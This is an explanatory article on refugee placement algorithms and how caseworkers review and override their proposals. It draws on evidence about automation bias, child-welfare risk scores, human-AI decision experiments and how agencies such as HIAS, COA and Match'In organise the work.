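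Staff can also misjudge how many people will arrive. In simulations by Ahani and colleagues, results worsened faster when arrivals exceeded the forecast than when they fell short of it, because the best offices were already full when the later arrivals came. A caseworker who can't decide between two plausible forecasts should therefore lean towards the higher one. The researchers also had the program plan for a range of totals instead of one. This helped somewhat when the forecast was too low, but slightly reduced employment when the forecast was right.

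### Overrides change each other's cost

The override cost on a card assumes that everything else stays free to move. After one override, the costs of the others can change in either direction:

| Forced placements | Best remaining total | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | – |
| Case 1 to A | 1.15 | 0.20 |
| Case 3 to B | 1.20 | 0.15 |
| Case 1 to A and case 3 to B | 1.15 | 0.20 |
| Case 1 to C | 1.20 | 0.15 |
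| Case 2 to B | 1.15 | 0.20 |
| Case 1 to C and case 2 to B | 0.95 | 0.40 |

The separate losses from sending case 1 to A and case 3 to B add up to 0.35, but making both overrides loses only 0.20, because moving case 1 to A frees B for case 3 at no further loss. A caseworker who had turned down case 3's request because of the 0.15 loss should reconsider it if case 1 goes to A. The last three rows show that two overrides can also lose more together than separately. Sending case 1 to C and case 2 to B loses 0.40, more than the 0.35 sum of their separate losses, because it leaves A, the most valuable place, to case 3, which gains least from it.

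The remedy is to rematch the remaining cases after every change and check the new costs. This is easy to forget when several caseworkers share a list, since the cost each one sees doesn't account for the changes the others are about to make. Old locks also need checking. If case 2 withdraws, the program would send case 1 to A anyway, so a lock on that placement only restricts the next rematch.

### One family's interest and the total

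So far, a loss to other families has counted as a reason against an override. Not everyone accepts this, because a caseworker who follows the program sends case 1 to B while believing the family would do better in A, and the family has not agreed to go to B for the benefit of others.

The defence begins with the shortage of places. All three cases score highest in A, which has only one place, so two of them must go elsewhere. Case 1 has no prior right to the place, and having its file opened first is a weak reason to give it the place. The program gives A to the case that would lose most by going elsewhere.

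Bansak and colleagues also argue that a refugee behind a "veil of ignorance", who didn't yet know their own circumstances, would have reason to prefer the algorithm. In the Swiss trial, GeoMatch's proposals raised the share of months in work over three years by 2.2 percentage points, from 22.3%. After 36 months, someone was working in 47.7% of the cases with random proposals, and the figure was 5.2 points higher with GeoMatch. The researchers also compared the whole spread of results and found no sign that the gains came at the expense of people who did badly.

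That is a good argument for using the program but a weaker one against making an exception. Results can improve at every level of the distribution while some families do worse than they would have otherwise, and a caseworker is responsible for a particular family. The trial also compared GeoMatch with random placement, so it can't show whether following every proposal is better than following nearly all of them.

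The principle of "first, do no harm", at least as researchers have defined it, doesn't protect the individual family either. Lee and colleagues call a matching harmful if the whole group would have had less employment than under the old way of placing people. An algorithm can therefore leave one family much worse off and still count as harmless if enough others gain. They warn that the predictions may be unreliable for the places where the algorithm would send people. If so, the family may give something up without any rise in total employment.

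Maximizing the total is hardest to defend when the family that loses out already had poor prospects. For example, two families might need placing when two towns have one place each. The first family scores 0.60 in the better town and 0.30 in the other, and the second scores 0.20 and 0.05. The program gives the better town to the first family, because the total is then 0.65 instead of 0.50, but this leaves the second family with a score of only 0.05. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off would swap them and accept a total that is 0.15 lower. The three-case example has no such conflict, since forcing case 1 into A would leave some other family with 0.25 or less, which is below the lowest score in the best matching. A caseworker can therefore consider who loses as well as how much. But the agency should decide how far to favour the worst-off, because otherwise a family's chances would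 depend on which caseworker handles its case.

Families might also want something other than the best chance of a job. Switzerland ignores their preferences except in narrow legal cases, such as close family ties or health needs. *Enabling Trade-offs in Machine Learning-based Matching for Refugee Resettlement* (Olberg and Seuken, 2022) collects the arguments against this: families may know best where they will thrive, having no say is disempowering, and in Finland some people withdrew their asylum applications after the authorities disregarded their wishes.

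*Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching* estimates how much predicted employment falls when placements follow families' preferences, using data on 561 families who reached the United States in the third quarter of 2016. The researchers inferred these preferences from which kinds of refugees later moved away from each location, rather than asking the families. When the algorithm gave priority to preferences, 25% of families got one of their top three locations and predicted employment was 41%. When it maximised employment, 15% got a top-three location and predicted employment was just under 52%. Giving up 11 points of employment gave only one more family in ten a top-three location, mainly because most families seemed to want the same places.

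Stated preferences may vary more. HIAS collected some for RUTH, a system that matched Ukrainians with American sponsors. In *Optimizing Sponsored Humanitarian Parole*, Farajzadeh, Killea and colleagues (2023) found that these preferences were diverse, though large cities were popular. A family at the head of RUTH's queue decided for itself whether to accept the sponsor on offer or wait for one in the place it liked best. Staff still asked for the power to override matches by hand, and the developers agreed, although this weakened the system's guarantees, including the guarantee that no family would lose a place it wanted to someone with lower priority. An override in such a system harms whoever was next in the queue, and that harm would not show up in total employment figures.

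In the American data, the places families seemed to prefer were almost unrelated to those where the model predicted they would find work (an average correlation of 0.03). The researchers suggest telling refugees about their job prospects so that they can choose better. But many refugees may want something else more than an early job. Berlin Governance Platform's *Transition to Stability* (2025) reports that, a year after moving to Germany through Re:Match, 53% of the adults who answered a survey were in full-time language classes and only 15% were working or looking for work. Most of them would be counted as failures under an early-employment score. Yet 63% thought their city was a good match, and 72% called the matching fair and transparent. Only 32 people answered, all of whom had volunteered for the scheme, so the figures show only that such a result is possible.

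Olberg and Seuken propose a compromise in which officers decide beforehand how much total employment they will give up. Families then choose in random order, and each gets its favourite location as long as the remaining families can still be placed without exceeding that loss. In the three-case example, an agency that requires 90% of the maximum needs a total of at least 1.215, so it has to refuse case 1's request for A. At 85%, the minimum falls to about 1.148, and the agency can grant the request if case 1 chooses first. Case 3 can then have B if it asks for it, which leaves case 2 with C and a score of 0.20, although case 2 had the most to lose. An agency could limit the total employment lost to its value-based overrides in the same way, but it would have to decide who gets to use that allowance first.

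## How people misjudge algorithmic advice, and whether explanations help

An override procedure works only if caseworkers notice which proposals need a closer look. They can err by following a proposal they should have rejected (over-reliance) or by rejecting one they should have followed (under-reliance).

| | Caseworker follows it | Caseworker overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposal is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
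| **Proposal is wrong** | Over-reliance | Justified override |

A proposal is "right" here if a caseworker who knew all the relevant facts, including the effect on other families, would leave it alone.

Agencies can easily count how often staff accept proposals, but that number says little by itself. Suppose 90 of 100 proposals are right, and two caseworkers each accept 90. One reads every file and rejects exactly the ten wrong proposals. The other reads nothing and rejects ten at random, which on average means nine right ones and one wrong one:

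| | Careful caseworker | Inattentive caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals followed | 90 | 81 |
| Right proposals overridden | 0 | 9 |
| Wrong proposals followed | 0 | 9 |
| Wrong proposals overridden | 10 | 1 |

Both have an acceptance rate of 90%. The inattentive caseworker makes 18 mistakes, eight more than someone who accepts everything.

The 97% acceptance rate in the Swiss trial is ambiguous in the same way. Perhaps 3% of the proposals were wrong and the officers caught them all, or more were wrong and the officers rarely checked. The officers had little information for judging a family's job prospects. According to Bansak and colleagues, the Swiss register doesn't record education, occupation or work history.

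That trial appears to be the only published experiment with refugee placement staff. It varied the proposed canton but not the explanation, so nobody seems to have tested whether explanations help such staff make better overrides. The evidence has to come from other fields, mainly child protection, and from experiments with the public.

### Why people follow too much or too little

In psychology, automation bias means following a system's advice despite having information that shows it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews the research and distinguishes errors of omission from errors of commission. In placement, a caseworker would make an error of omission by overlooking a note about a wheelchair because the screen shows no exclamation mark. They would make an error of commission by sending a family to an office because the screen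 lists an interpreter there, despite having an email saying that the interpreter has left.

Complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias more likely. Both apply to a weekly meeting with a long list of cases, where accepting a proposal takes a click and checking it may take a phone call.

Another proposed cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first suggestion. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) describes eye doctors who used software that marks signs of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The marks sped up their work, but the doctors found them misleading because the software looked only for that disease, not for glaucoma or tumours. An employment score could narrow a caseworker's attention in the same way, because it is the only thing about the family that the software has already measured.

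Fear of blame could make caseworkers either more or less willing to override the algorithm. If a family does badly after an override, the caseworker may be held personally responsible, whereas someone who followed the proposal can blame the software. But De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias. The effect probably depends on whether managers ask about accepted proposals as well as rejected ones.

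Under-reliance often starts with a visible mistake. People who repeatedly see an algorithm make the same error rely on it less, even when it is still more accurate than they are. Giving them some control over the output reduces this effect. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found over-reliance in tasks with a knowable answer, such as reading cockpit instruments, and under-reliance in forecasting, where some errors are unavoidable.

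Placement involves forecasting, and its failures are easy to see. At HIAS's employment rate, staff using a perfectly calibrated model would still hear that about two in three of the people they placed were out of work after 90 days. Some proposals also look like mistakes when they aren't, such as sending case 1 to B when its score is higher in A. An explanation is useful here, because a caseworker who knows about case 2 has no reason to count the proposal as an error.

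### When the score on the screen was wrong

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that shows a score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. A fault then made some database queries wrongly return zero, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done, using data on 11,802 reports.

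Staff often acted as if they had seen the correct score. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. The investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since more than half of those for underestimated reports led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. The tool marked the highest-risk reports as "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated. They investigated 66% of all reports with that mark and 57% of those marked by mistake.

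The main result could also be explained by staff ignoring the score and simply listening to the caller. They would still have agreed with the correct score more often than with the faulty one, because the correct score reflects real risk. The researchers argue against this by showing that behaviour changed when the tool arrived. Before then, staff investigated 58% of the reports that the tool would have marked as mandatory. Afterwards this rose to 71%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. Yet among these high-risk reports, staff were about as likely to investigate when the displayed score was far too low as when it was correct, which is hard to reconcile with high scores having caused the rise. Most of the errors were small, so there are few reports with large enough errors to settle the question.

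Staff also had good ways to check the score. They had heard the allegation, could open the records that contained the correct data, and had learned the job before the tool existed. New staff who have always worked with a score might do worse. The staff in this case saw the score without an explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that an explanation might have exposed the fault, or might have looked so complete that staff stopped opening the records.

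### Overrides and racial disparities

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied the same tool and compared staff's decisions with what the tool would have done on its own. The county later supplied better data, and the researchers repeated the calculations. The revised figures are in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* by Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022):

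| Children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The first two rows are nearly the same, although the paper's title suggests that staff made decisions fairer. Staff kept the tool from widening the gap, mostly by continuing to decide much as they had before. The last row assumes that the county would have investigated every child the tool rated high-risk, which the county never planned to do.

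Staff overrode the algorithm partly because they gave old records less weight. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, the research lab GroupLens (2022) quotes a worker who said that a ten-year-old prison sentence "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The worker was reading the records only for signs of drug use.

A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better, since that depends on which children were in danger. The first analysis found that the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than staff using it, and the second found that the tool alone was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion either way. An agency that wants to know whether its caseworkers are more accurate than the software should expect the same difficulty, because changing which records are included can reverse the result.

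### Two randomised trials

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides stronger evidence from a randomised trial in Colorado, which covered 4,681 children reported to one county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five staff decided each morning which families to investigate. For a random set of households, they could look up a score from 1 to 20, and they did so in at least 73% of those cases. They knew what went into the score but saw no explanation of why a particular child's score was high or low.

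When staff had the score, children's later hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower, though this just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). An index that combines six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers chose the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them. They found no clear effect on later reports to the county or on removals from home.

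Staff seem to have achieved this by choosing better among families with similar scores. They weren't following the score, since they investigated no more families than before, and no more of the children with high scores. Judging by notes from the meetings, they may have chosen better because the score summarised the family's history, which they would otherwise have had to piece together, and they talked more about what had changed in the household. Grimon and Mills estimate that staff with the score did better than the score alone would have done, but they had to calculate this because no group of children in the trial had an algorithm deciding for them.

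In Northampton County, supervisors' decisions did move towards the score. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised access to a score for 4,752 referrals over 14 months. When supervisors could see the score, they arranged more foster placements and services for children at the highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later maltreatment referrals fell, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities. Outcomes improved in both trials, so how closely staff follow a score seems to be a poor guide to how much it helps them.

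Discretion doesn't always work this well. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. Part of the difference is likely that child-protection staff could see the new allegation, which the Colorado model never received, and discretion doesn't help much without information the model lacks.

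### What is different about placement

Child-protection agencies also have to divide investigators' limited time among families, but each score describes one household and does not depend on the other calls that day. A refugee placement proposal can change because another family has arrived or withdrawn. A caseworker may therefore be right about the family and still be wrong to override the proposal, an error that has no counterpart in the Allegheny data.

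Staff can also learn from a phone call that a child is in danger, but a caseworker can't learn from an interview that a couple's score is 0.60 in A and 0.50 in B. The Allegheny study supports the idea that staff notice when a score conflicts with something they know. In placement, that would mean noticing that the program has recorded a fluent English speaker as speaking no English. The study does not support a caseworker's feeling that the gap between two towns is smaller than the model estimates.

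### What explanations do in experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI advice did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Neither adding an explanation nor showing how confident the system was made a significant difference.

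What did matter was whether the person or the system was better at the task to begin with. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks:

| Share of correct answers | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

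This is likely because people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust their own judgment, while people who are poor at it override the system in the wrong cases.

A placement decision contains both kinds of task. In the LIRS simulation, staff's placements achieved barely more of the possible employment than random placements did, so forecasting jobs is probably like the hotel review task. Deciding whether a woman on dialysis can manage the bus journey to the hospital is closer to the bird task, because staff have facts that the model doesn't. One option is to divide the decisions between staff and software, which *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (2025) studies. Where staff review every proposal, an explanation should direct them to the questions on which they have information the model lacks.

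An average of zero can hide effects in opposite directions. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) checked whether participants in the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis were ever told the correct answers. Only ten of the papers included such feedback. With explanations but no feedback, people working with an AI scored 0.31 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone. With both explanations and feedback, they scored 0.30 above, though that figure rests on only 24 results and the true effect could plausibly be zero. These figures compare different studies, none of which varied the feedback itself, so some other difference between the studies may explain the gap.

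If explanations need feedback to be useful, placement is a bad setting for them, because outcomes arrive months or years later and nobody learns how the family would have done elsewhere. Staff can get immediate feedback only on how a placement affects other families, which the program can calculate. A caseworker could guess how much the other families would lose if case 1 moved to A, then rerun the matching and see that the loss is 0.30. With practice, staff might learn which offices have places that other families badly need. Nobody appears to have tried this.

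### More acceptance without more discernment

A recent experiment shows how an explanation can improve results without improving judgement. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge the prices of 16 used cars each, with advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the advice. Others also saw what the system had concluded from the photographs and from the technical data separately, or a written explanation, or both. The table compares the people who saw the least with those who saw the most:

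| Share of all decisions | Advice only | Separate conclusions and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Right advice rejected | 24.2% | 17.0% |
| Wrong advice followed | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 10.9% | 8.9% |

With transparency, the share of correct decisions rose from 62% to 67% because participants agreed with the system more often, and it was usually right. But they caught fewer of its errors. Someone who accepted all of its advice without looking at the cars would have scored 75%.

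Written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 70% to 75% and had no detectable effect on how often people caught wrong advice. Showing the separate conclusions also raised acceptance of correct advice by about five percentage points, but it reduced the share of wrong advice that people caught from 42% to 36%.

The harm occurred when the two conclusions for a car agreed. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate correctness, but people treated it as confirmation, and the share of errors they caught fell from 37.5% to 25%. Showing people that the conclusions disagreed had almost no effect.

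Placement software often reports this kind of agreement. The line "in nine of ten simulated futures, the best plan sent this family to B" sounds like nine separate opinions, but all ten simulations use the same employment scores, so an error in B's score affects every one of them. The line "A scored higher in 910 of 1,000 versions of the model" has the same problem, because every version was trained on the same files and has the same blind spots. A caseworker could easily take either number as a reason not to check whether the family needs to live near a hospital.

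Details of the calculation can distract people too. Mishra and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people who could see how a model reached its prediction were less likely to notice large errors, apparently because they studied the model instead of the case. Knowledge of the subject seems to help more. When the advice about a car was wrong, participants who knew more about cars were more likely to reject it.

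### When checking is cheap

*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five earlier studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations made people less likely to follow wrong advice only when checking it took less effort than doing the task unaided. This fits the car experiment, where the explanation described how the system had reached its result but gave people no new way to find out what the car was worth.

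The parts of an explanation card differ a great deal in how easily a caseworker can check them. "The record says both adults speak English" can be checked in seconds against the file or with a phone call. "A has one place left" can be checked with one call to the office. A caseworker can't check "English speakers have done better in A (+0.11)" and can only judge whether it is plausible. The override cost falls in between, because a caseworker can look at the two or three real families who move in a rematch, but not at the simulated ones.

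A correlation in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Participants could use an AI system's explanations, the evidence underlying its advice, or both. Those who used the explanations more tended to report relying on the system more, while those who used the evidence more tended to report relying on it less. The link with explanations was weak (a correlation of 0.26). Reliance may also have affected what participants used, since people who distrust a system have more reason to look at the evidence. Lower reliance is an improvement only if people reject wrong advice more often than right advice, and these figures don't show whether they did.

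### Judging the case before seeing the proposal

Another approach changes when people see the advice. Researchers call designs "cognitive forcing" when they make people think before accepting a suggestion, for example by asking for their own answer first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that asking people to consider why a suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. The designs that worked best were often the ones people found most frustrating or cumbersome. An agency might therefore see good results in a short trial, then find staff entering meaningless answers to get past the step.

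Forcing designs have also failed. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs didn't reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The task is closer to placement than most laboratory tasks are, because it involves using a file to predict how a person's life will go.

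Copying the usual design into placement could also cause under-reliance. If caseworkers have to name a town before seeing the proposal, they will probably name the one that seems best for the family, which for case 1 is A. This first answer will often be wrong because they can't know what other families would lose, but they may be reluctant to give it up once they have committed to it.

A better version would first ask the caseworker to list the family's requirements, such as a hospital with a dialysis unit, a Tigrinya interpreter, or no placement near a named relative. The caseworker can judge these without knowing who else is waiting, and then compare the list with the proposed location. This resembles "hear the story first", one of the remedies in the study of eye doctors. The adaptation is reasonable, but it has not been tested directly.

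### What to put on the card

On present evidence, the most useful lines on a card are those that a caseworker can check quickly: the facts in the family's record, the places left, and the facts that the model doesn't use. The list of unused facts shows staff where their own information is likely to be better than the program's, though it doesn't explain the proposal. In the meta-analysis, people and software did well together where people had that advantage, and the Colorado teams seem to have made use of it.

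The case for showing caseworkers the override cost is weaker, because no experiment has tested it on anyone who places people. But staff can't work it out themselves, and a list of the families who would move makes it easier to check.

A measure of uncertainty should come with an explanation of what it means for the advice. Confidence displays made no significant difference across the pooled experiments, and the car buyers didn't act on visible disagreement. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing such signals only when there is a conflict, and saying what the conflict means for the advice. On the card for case 1, "probably between −0.02 and 0.22" would become "The records can't reliably separate A from B for this family. The proposal rests mainly on what other families would lose."

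The breakdown of the score into English, age and work experience is the hardest part to defend, because this kind of explanation makes advice more persuasive without making it easier to check. It is still useful when a caseworker suspects that the model has misread a fact, so it could appear on request instead of on every card.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found in experiments set in medicine that general warnings about AI mistakes reduced the influence of biased AI advice on people's decisions. But a warning that applies equally to every proposal can't help a caseworker tell good proposals from bad ones, and may lead to more rejections of both. A more specific warning, such as "This model has no data on disability", can help a caseworker see which files to open.

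## Organising the work so that staff can really say no

A caseworker who spots an error on the explanation card can correct it only with enough time to make a phone call and the authority to change the placement. The objection also has to come before someone else settles the matter. Agencies have arranged this in very different ways:

| | HIAS (Annie) | Netherlands (GeoMatch) | Germany (Match'In) |
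|---|---|---|---|
| Who meets the family before the decision | Usually nobody, as staff work from a file | A COA employee, in an intake interview | An adviser or social worker in a reception centre |
| What the software offers | One location for each case | Three regions | A ranking of municipalities |
| Who receives it | The caseworker | The employee who held the interview | An official at the allocation authority |
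| Who chooses | The same caseworker | A separate decision-maker | The same official |
| How to disagree | Move the family's tile | Add up to three other regions | Pick a municipality further down |

### Who knows the family and who decides

At HIAS, the same caseworker handled the proposal and made the decision. The caseworker could reject a placement by dragging a tile, and the colours showed roughly how much the move would harm later arrivals. The weakness was that the caseworker had limited information about the family, because the local staff who would come to know them best met them only after they had landed, when the town had already been chosen.

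In Match'In, one group of staff collects the information and another decides. Sauer, Wenzel and colleagues describe in *Match'In* how counsellors in the reception centres enter each person's answers to a questionnaire. The program applies 64 rules to these answers to build an imaginary ideal municipality. For example, if someone has trouble climbing stairs, a rule can set the need for barrier-free housing to the maximum. The program then compares this ideal with the real municipalities on 87 criteria and ranks them by similarity. An official at the allocation authority uses the ranking and other information to decide where to place the person.

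In Hesse, the two groups even worked for different authorities. In *Match'In*, Bendel and Müller (2024) report that the regional authority in Gießen ran initial reception, while the one in Darmstadt made the allocations. A social worker who heard something important that fitted none of the questions had to pass it on to an official in Darmstadt who had probably never met the refugee.

FAU's *“Match’In” Pilot Project* (2025) reports that allocation staff received broader information about both refugees and municipalities and could use their discretion more systematically. This is plausible, because the ordinary German procedure relies mainly on quotas and gives officials little information about anyone's needs. But the 2024 version gave no reasons for a particular ranking, so an official could see that a town came first without knowing whether this was because of its hospital or its sports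 clubs. The software had only prewritten texts to help people use it, and explanations of the recommendations were planned for the next version.

Overruling the program also doesn't correct the information it uses. Sauer and colleagues decided against feeding placement decisions back into it automatically, so an administrator has to enter anything new. This stops one official's mistake from spreading to later cases. But if a women's counselling centre has closed, an official who avoids that town for one woman also has to report the closure, or the next woman's ranking will contain the same error.

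In Re:Match, the refugees decided whether to accept a match, because they knew most about their own families. *Datengestütztes Matching von Schutzsuchenden und Städten*, by Ertl, Celeste and colleagues, describes the procedure. A local organisation interviewed the refugees in person. The refugees then received their match with the reasons for it, and the city received the reasons too. In the other three systems, what a family knows about its own needs counts only if a member of staff passes it on.

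### Two readings of the Dutch procedure

Before GeoMatch, a COA employee interviewed the refugee and recorded "hard" criteria, such as job opportunities, close relatives and medical advice, and "soft" criteria, such as more distant relatives and ties to a region. The employee then drafted a recommendation, which generally followed from the interview. Now, according to Alajak and colleagues, the employee receives three regions from GeoMatch after the interview but before drafting advice. The employee may add up to three more, and a separate decision-maker chooses from the list of three to six.

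Alajak and colleagues argue that this diminishes the employee's role. Because the charts are withheld, staff can't challenge the model's reasoning or explain it to the refugee. The refugee has no direct say in the final choice either. Even if the refugee and the employee both ask for a region because of family or community ties, the decision-maker can choose another.

The developer describes the same tool very differently. Stanford University reports that frontline workers "retain full authority over final placement decisions" and can override any recommendation. The Immigration Policy Lab trains them to interpret the suggestions and tells them what information the tool can't take into account. It also works out with each agency how many recommendations to show and in what format.

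Both accounts can be accurate because they are largely about different people. Somebody at COA can reject all three of GeoMatch's regions, so the organisation keeps full authority. But that person isn't the interviewer, who, according to Alajak and colleagues, can add regions to the list but can't remove any.

Neither account shows what happens in practice. Alajak and colleagues worked from official documents and recommend that future researchers speak to caseworkers. Stanford University's article covers GeoMatch in general and doesn't discuss the Dutch division of labour. The separate decision-maker may not be new, since the interviewer also only made a recommendation under the old procedure.

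The result of doing nothing has certainly changed. Someone used to have to fill the gap when an interviewer wrote no recommendation, but now the decision-maker still receives three regions, all chosen by GeoMatch. Disagreeing takes extra work, and a colleague who has never met the family may discard the region the interviewer adds. COA's project plan also presents the tool as a way to make decisions more objective and less dependent on employees' intuition. An interviewer who has heard that argument from their employer may hesitate to add a region based on a remark in an interview.

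A small change to the form would give interviewers a stronger say in the cases that matter most. They could mark a region as unsuitable and give a reason, and the decision-maker would have to phone them before choosing it. The decision-maker would still make the final choice, but a warning about a violent relative in Twente would reach them before they placed the refugee there.

### One suggestion or several

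A single proposal makes disagreement obvious, because choosing any other location is an override. A list lets staff use what they know without rejecting the software's advice outright, but it also narrows the search. GeoMatch suggests three regions, so the interviewer has to think of the other 32 Dutch regions unaided, and one of those may be the only region with a suitable clinic.

Staff can also misread the order of a list. In the three-case example, the best matching assigns case 1 to B. If the software ranks the alternatives by override cost, C comes first, with a loss of 0.15, and A comes second, with a loss of 0.20. If it ranks all three locations by the family's own employment score, the order is A, B, C. A caseworker who mistakes the first list for the second will tell the family that its prospects are better in C than in A, although its score is 0.30 in C and 0.60 in A.

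Match'In ranks every participating municipality for one person at a time, but the allocation authority also has to send people to rural districts. In Rhineland-Palatinate, by September 2024, suitability values ran from 34% to 67% for cities and from 27% to 39% for rural districts, so cities were probably at the top of most people's rankings. An official who picks the fifth municipality on a list may agree with the ranking but need to fill a quota. A manager who counts every departure from first place as an override will badly overestimate how often staff disagree with the tool.

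No agency appears to have published a comparison of showing caseworkers one suggestion with showing them several. A reasonable starting point would be to show the proposed placement, the two alternatives that lower the algorithm's score least, with the reduction for each, and an option for "none of these". Without that option, caseworkers may feel they have chosen freely when they have only picked the least bad of three unsuitable placements.

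### Before or after a first judgement

Anchoring is a reason to show the proposal late. COA compromises by showing the employee the suggestions after the interview but before they write any advice. The suggestions therefore can't influence which questions the employee asks, but they can influence the advice.

COA could reverse those two steps, so that the employee names up to three regions before seeing GeoMatch's. An employee who names a place first may become attached to it and give GeoMatch's suggestions too little weight, but this risk is smaller than it would be at HIAS because at COA someone else makes the decision. The decision-maker would receive two lists drawn up separately, and a region on both would have some independent support.

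The reversal would take more time, because employees would have to draft advice for everyone, including the many refugees for whom the regions GeoMatch suggests are suitable. COA expects the tool to help place more than 35,000 refugees a year, or about 140 every working day. COA could ask employees for advice first only when the interview has revealed a medical need, a close relative or a threat.

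### Which cases should skip the tool

Some families have such a strong reason to be in one place that a proposal only creates work. American agencies and the Swiss trial kept most of these cases out of the matching from the start. Match'In does the same with a questionnaire that sorts people's circumstances into three groups:

- Some circumstances end participation, such as a legal right to join close family in a particular municipality, or a risk that taking part would put the person at a disadvantage.
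- Some end it only if the person asks, in which case the authority receives a direct recommendation for the municipality concerned.
- All the others go into the ranking, and the person can give double weight to the category that matters most to them.

The optional exit is worth copying. Suppose one of the couple in case 1 has a sister in A. A fixed rule would either send every family to its relatives or ignore siblings altogether. If staff ask instead, the couple can decide whether living near her matters more than all the other factors in the matching.

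Placing a case without the tool can still leave other families worse off. If case 1 takes the place in A before the program runs, the total falls from 1.35 to 1.15, as it would after an override, but nobody sees the loss because the program never proposed B. An agency that exempts more and more cases from the tool can therefore report a falling override rate while the losses to other families grow. It should calculate the losses from exemptions as well.

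Agencies may also exempt a whole group because the software can't handle it yet. Match'In's first phase covered only adults travelling alone. Match'In (2026) describes work with Rhineland-Palatinate to extend the tool to families, which requires weighing every member's needs and adding criteria such as childcare. Until that is finished, families stay in the ordinary procedure, even though one unsuitable placement affects several people.

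### Time to disagree

Suppose a caseworker has two hours for 30 cases. Reading a file and accepting the proposal takes two minutes, so the whole list takes an hour. A doubtful case needs another 15 minutes for a call to a local office or a hospital. The remaining hour is enough for four calls. If eight files contain something worth checking, four go unchecked, however good the explanations are. The manager will see at most four overrides in 30 cases, or 13%, and may conclude that the proposals are excellent.

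Supervision can also push staff towards accepting proposals. If an override needs a written reason and a signature while acceptance needs one click, staff will accept more proposals towards the end of a long list. The agency could require a signature only when the override cost exceeds a set amount, such as 0.15. A caseworker could then move a family without a colleague's agreement if the move hardly affected anyone else, but would need that agreement to send case 1 to A. The agency could also ask for a short reason for a few accepted proposals each week, so that accepting takes some effort too.

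Most of the work in Match'In comes at the beginning, because staff have to question everyone in detail whether or not anybody later disagrees with the ranking. Rhineland-Palatinate created two posts for the pilot. Diakonie, a church welfare organisation, did the work at one reception centre, and the ministry lent further staff. By 10 September 2024, Rhineland-Palatinate had registered 123 people and made 38 final placements, while Hesse had registered 109 and made 40. Bendel and Müller list effort and resources as a source of friction, and FAU also describes the data collection as time-consuming.

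The project's app, developed with Hesse, will have asylum seekers enter their own details. That should save social workers a lot of typing, and some people may disclose more to a screen than to an official. But if the app replaces the interview, there may be nobody who has met the person and can object to the ranking. An agency could use the time saved for a shorter conversation after the questionnaire, starting with whatever the person felt it had left out.

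### Briefing new staff

According to Stanford University, the Immigration Policy Lab writes new training materials for each agency and checks before launch whether the placement team is ready to use GeoMatch. Afterwards, it holds focus groups and regular meetings with caseworkers. The lab doesn't seem to have published any test of whether officers remember what the tool leaves out, or whether trained officers catch more errors than untrained ones.

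New staff who have always had a proposal on the screen may never learn to spot a problem in a file the way colleagues who placed families by hand for years can. No agency has published a training programme to address this, but a sensible one would begin with a week or two of past cases with the proposals hidden. Trainees would phone offices, list each family's requirements and propose locations, so that they learned what good information looks like.

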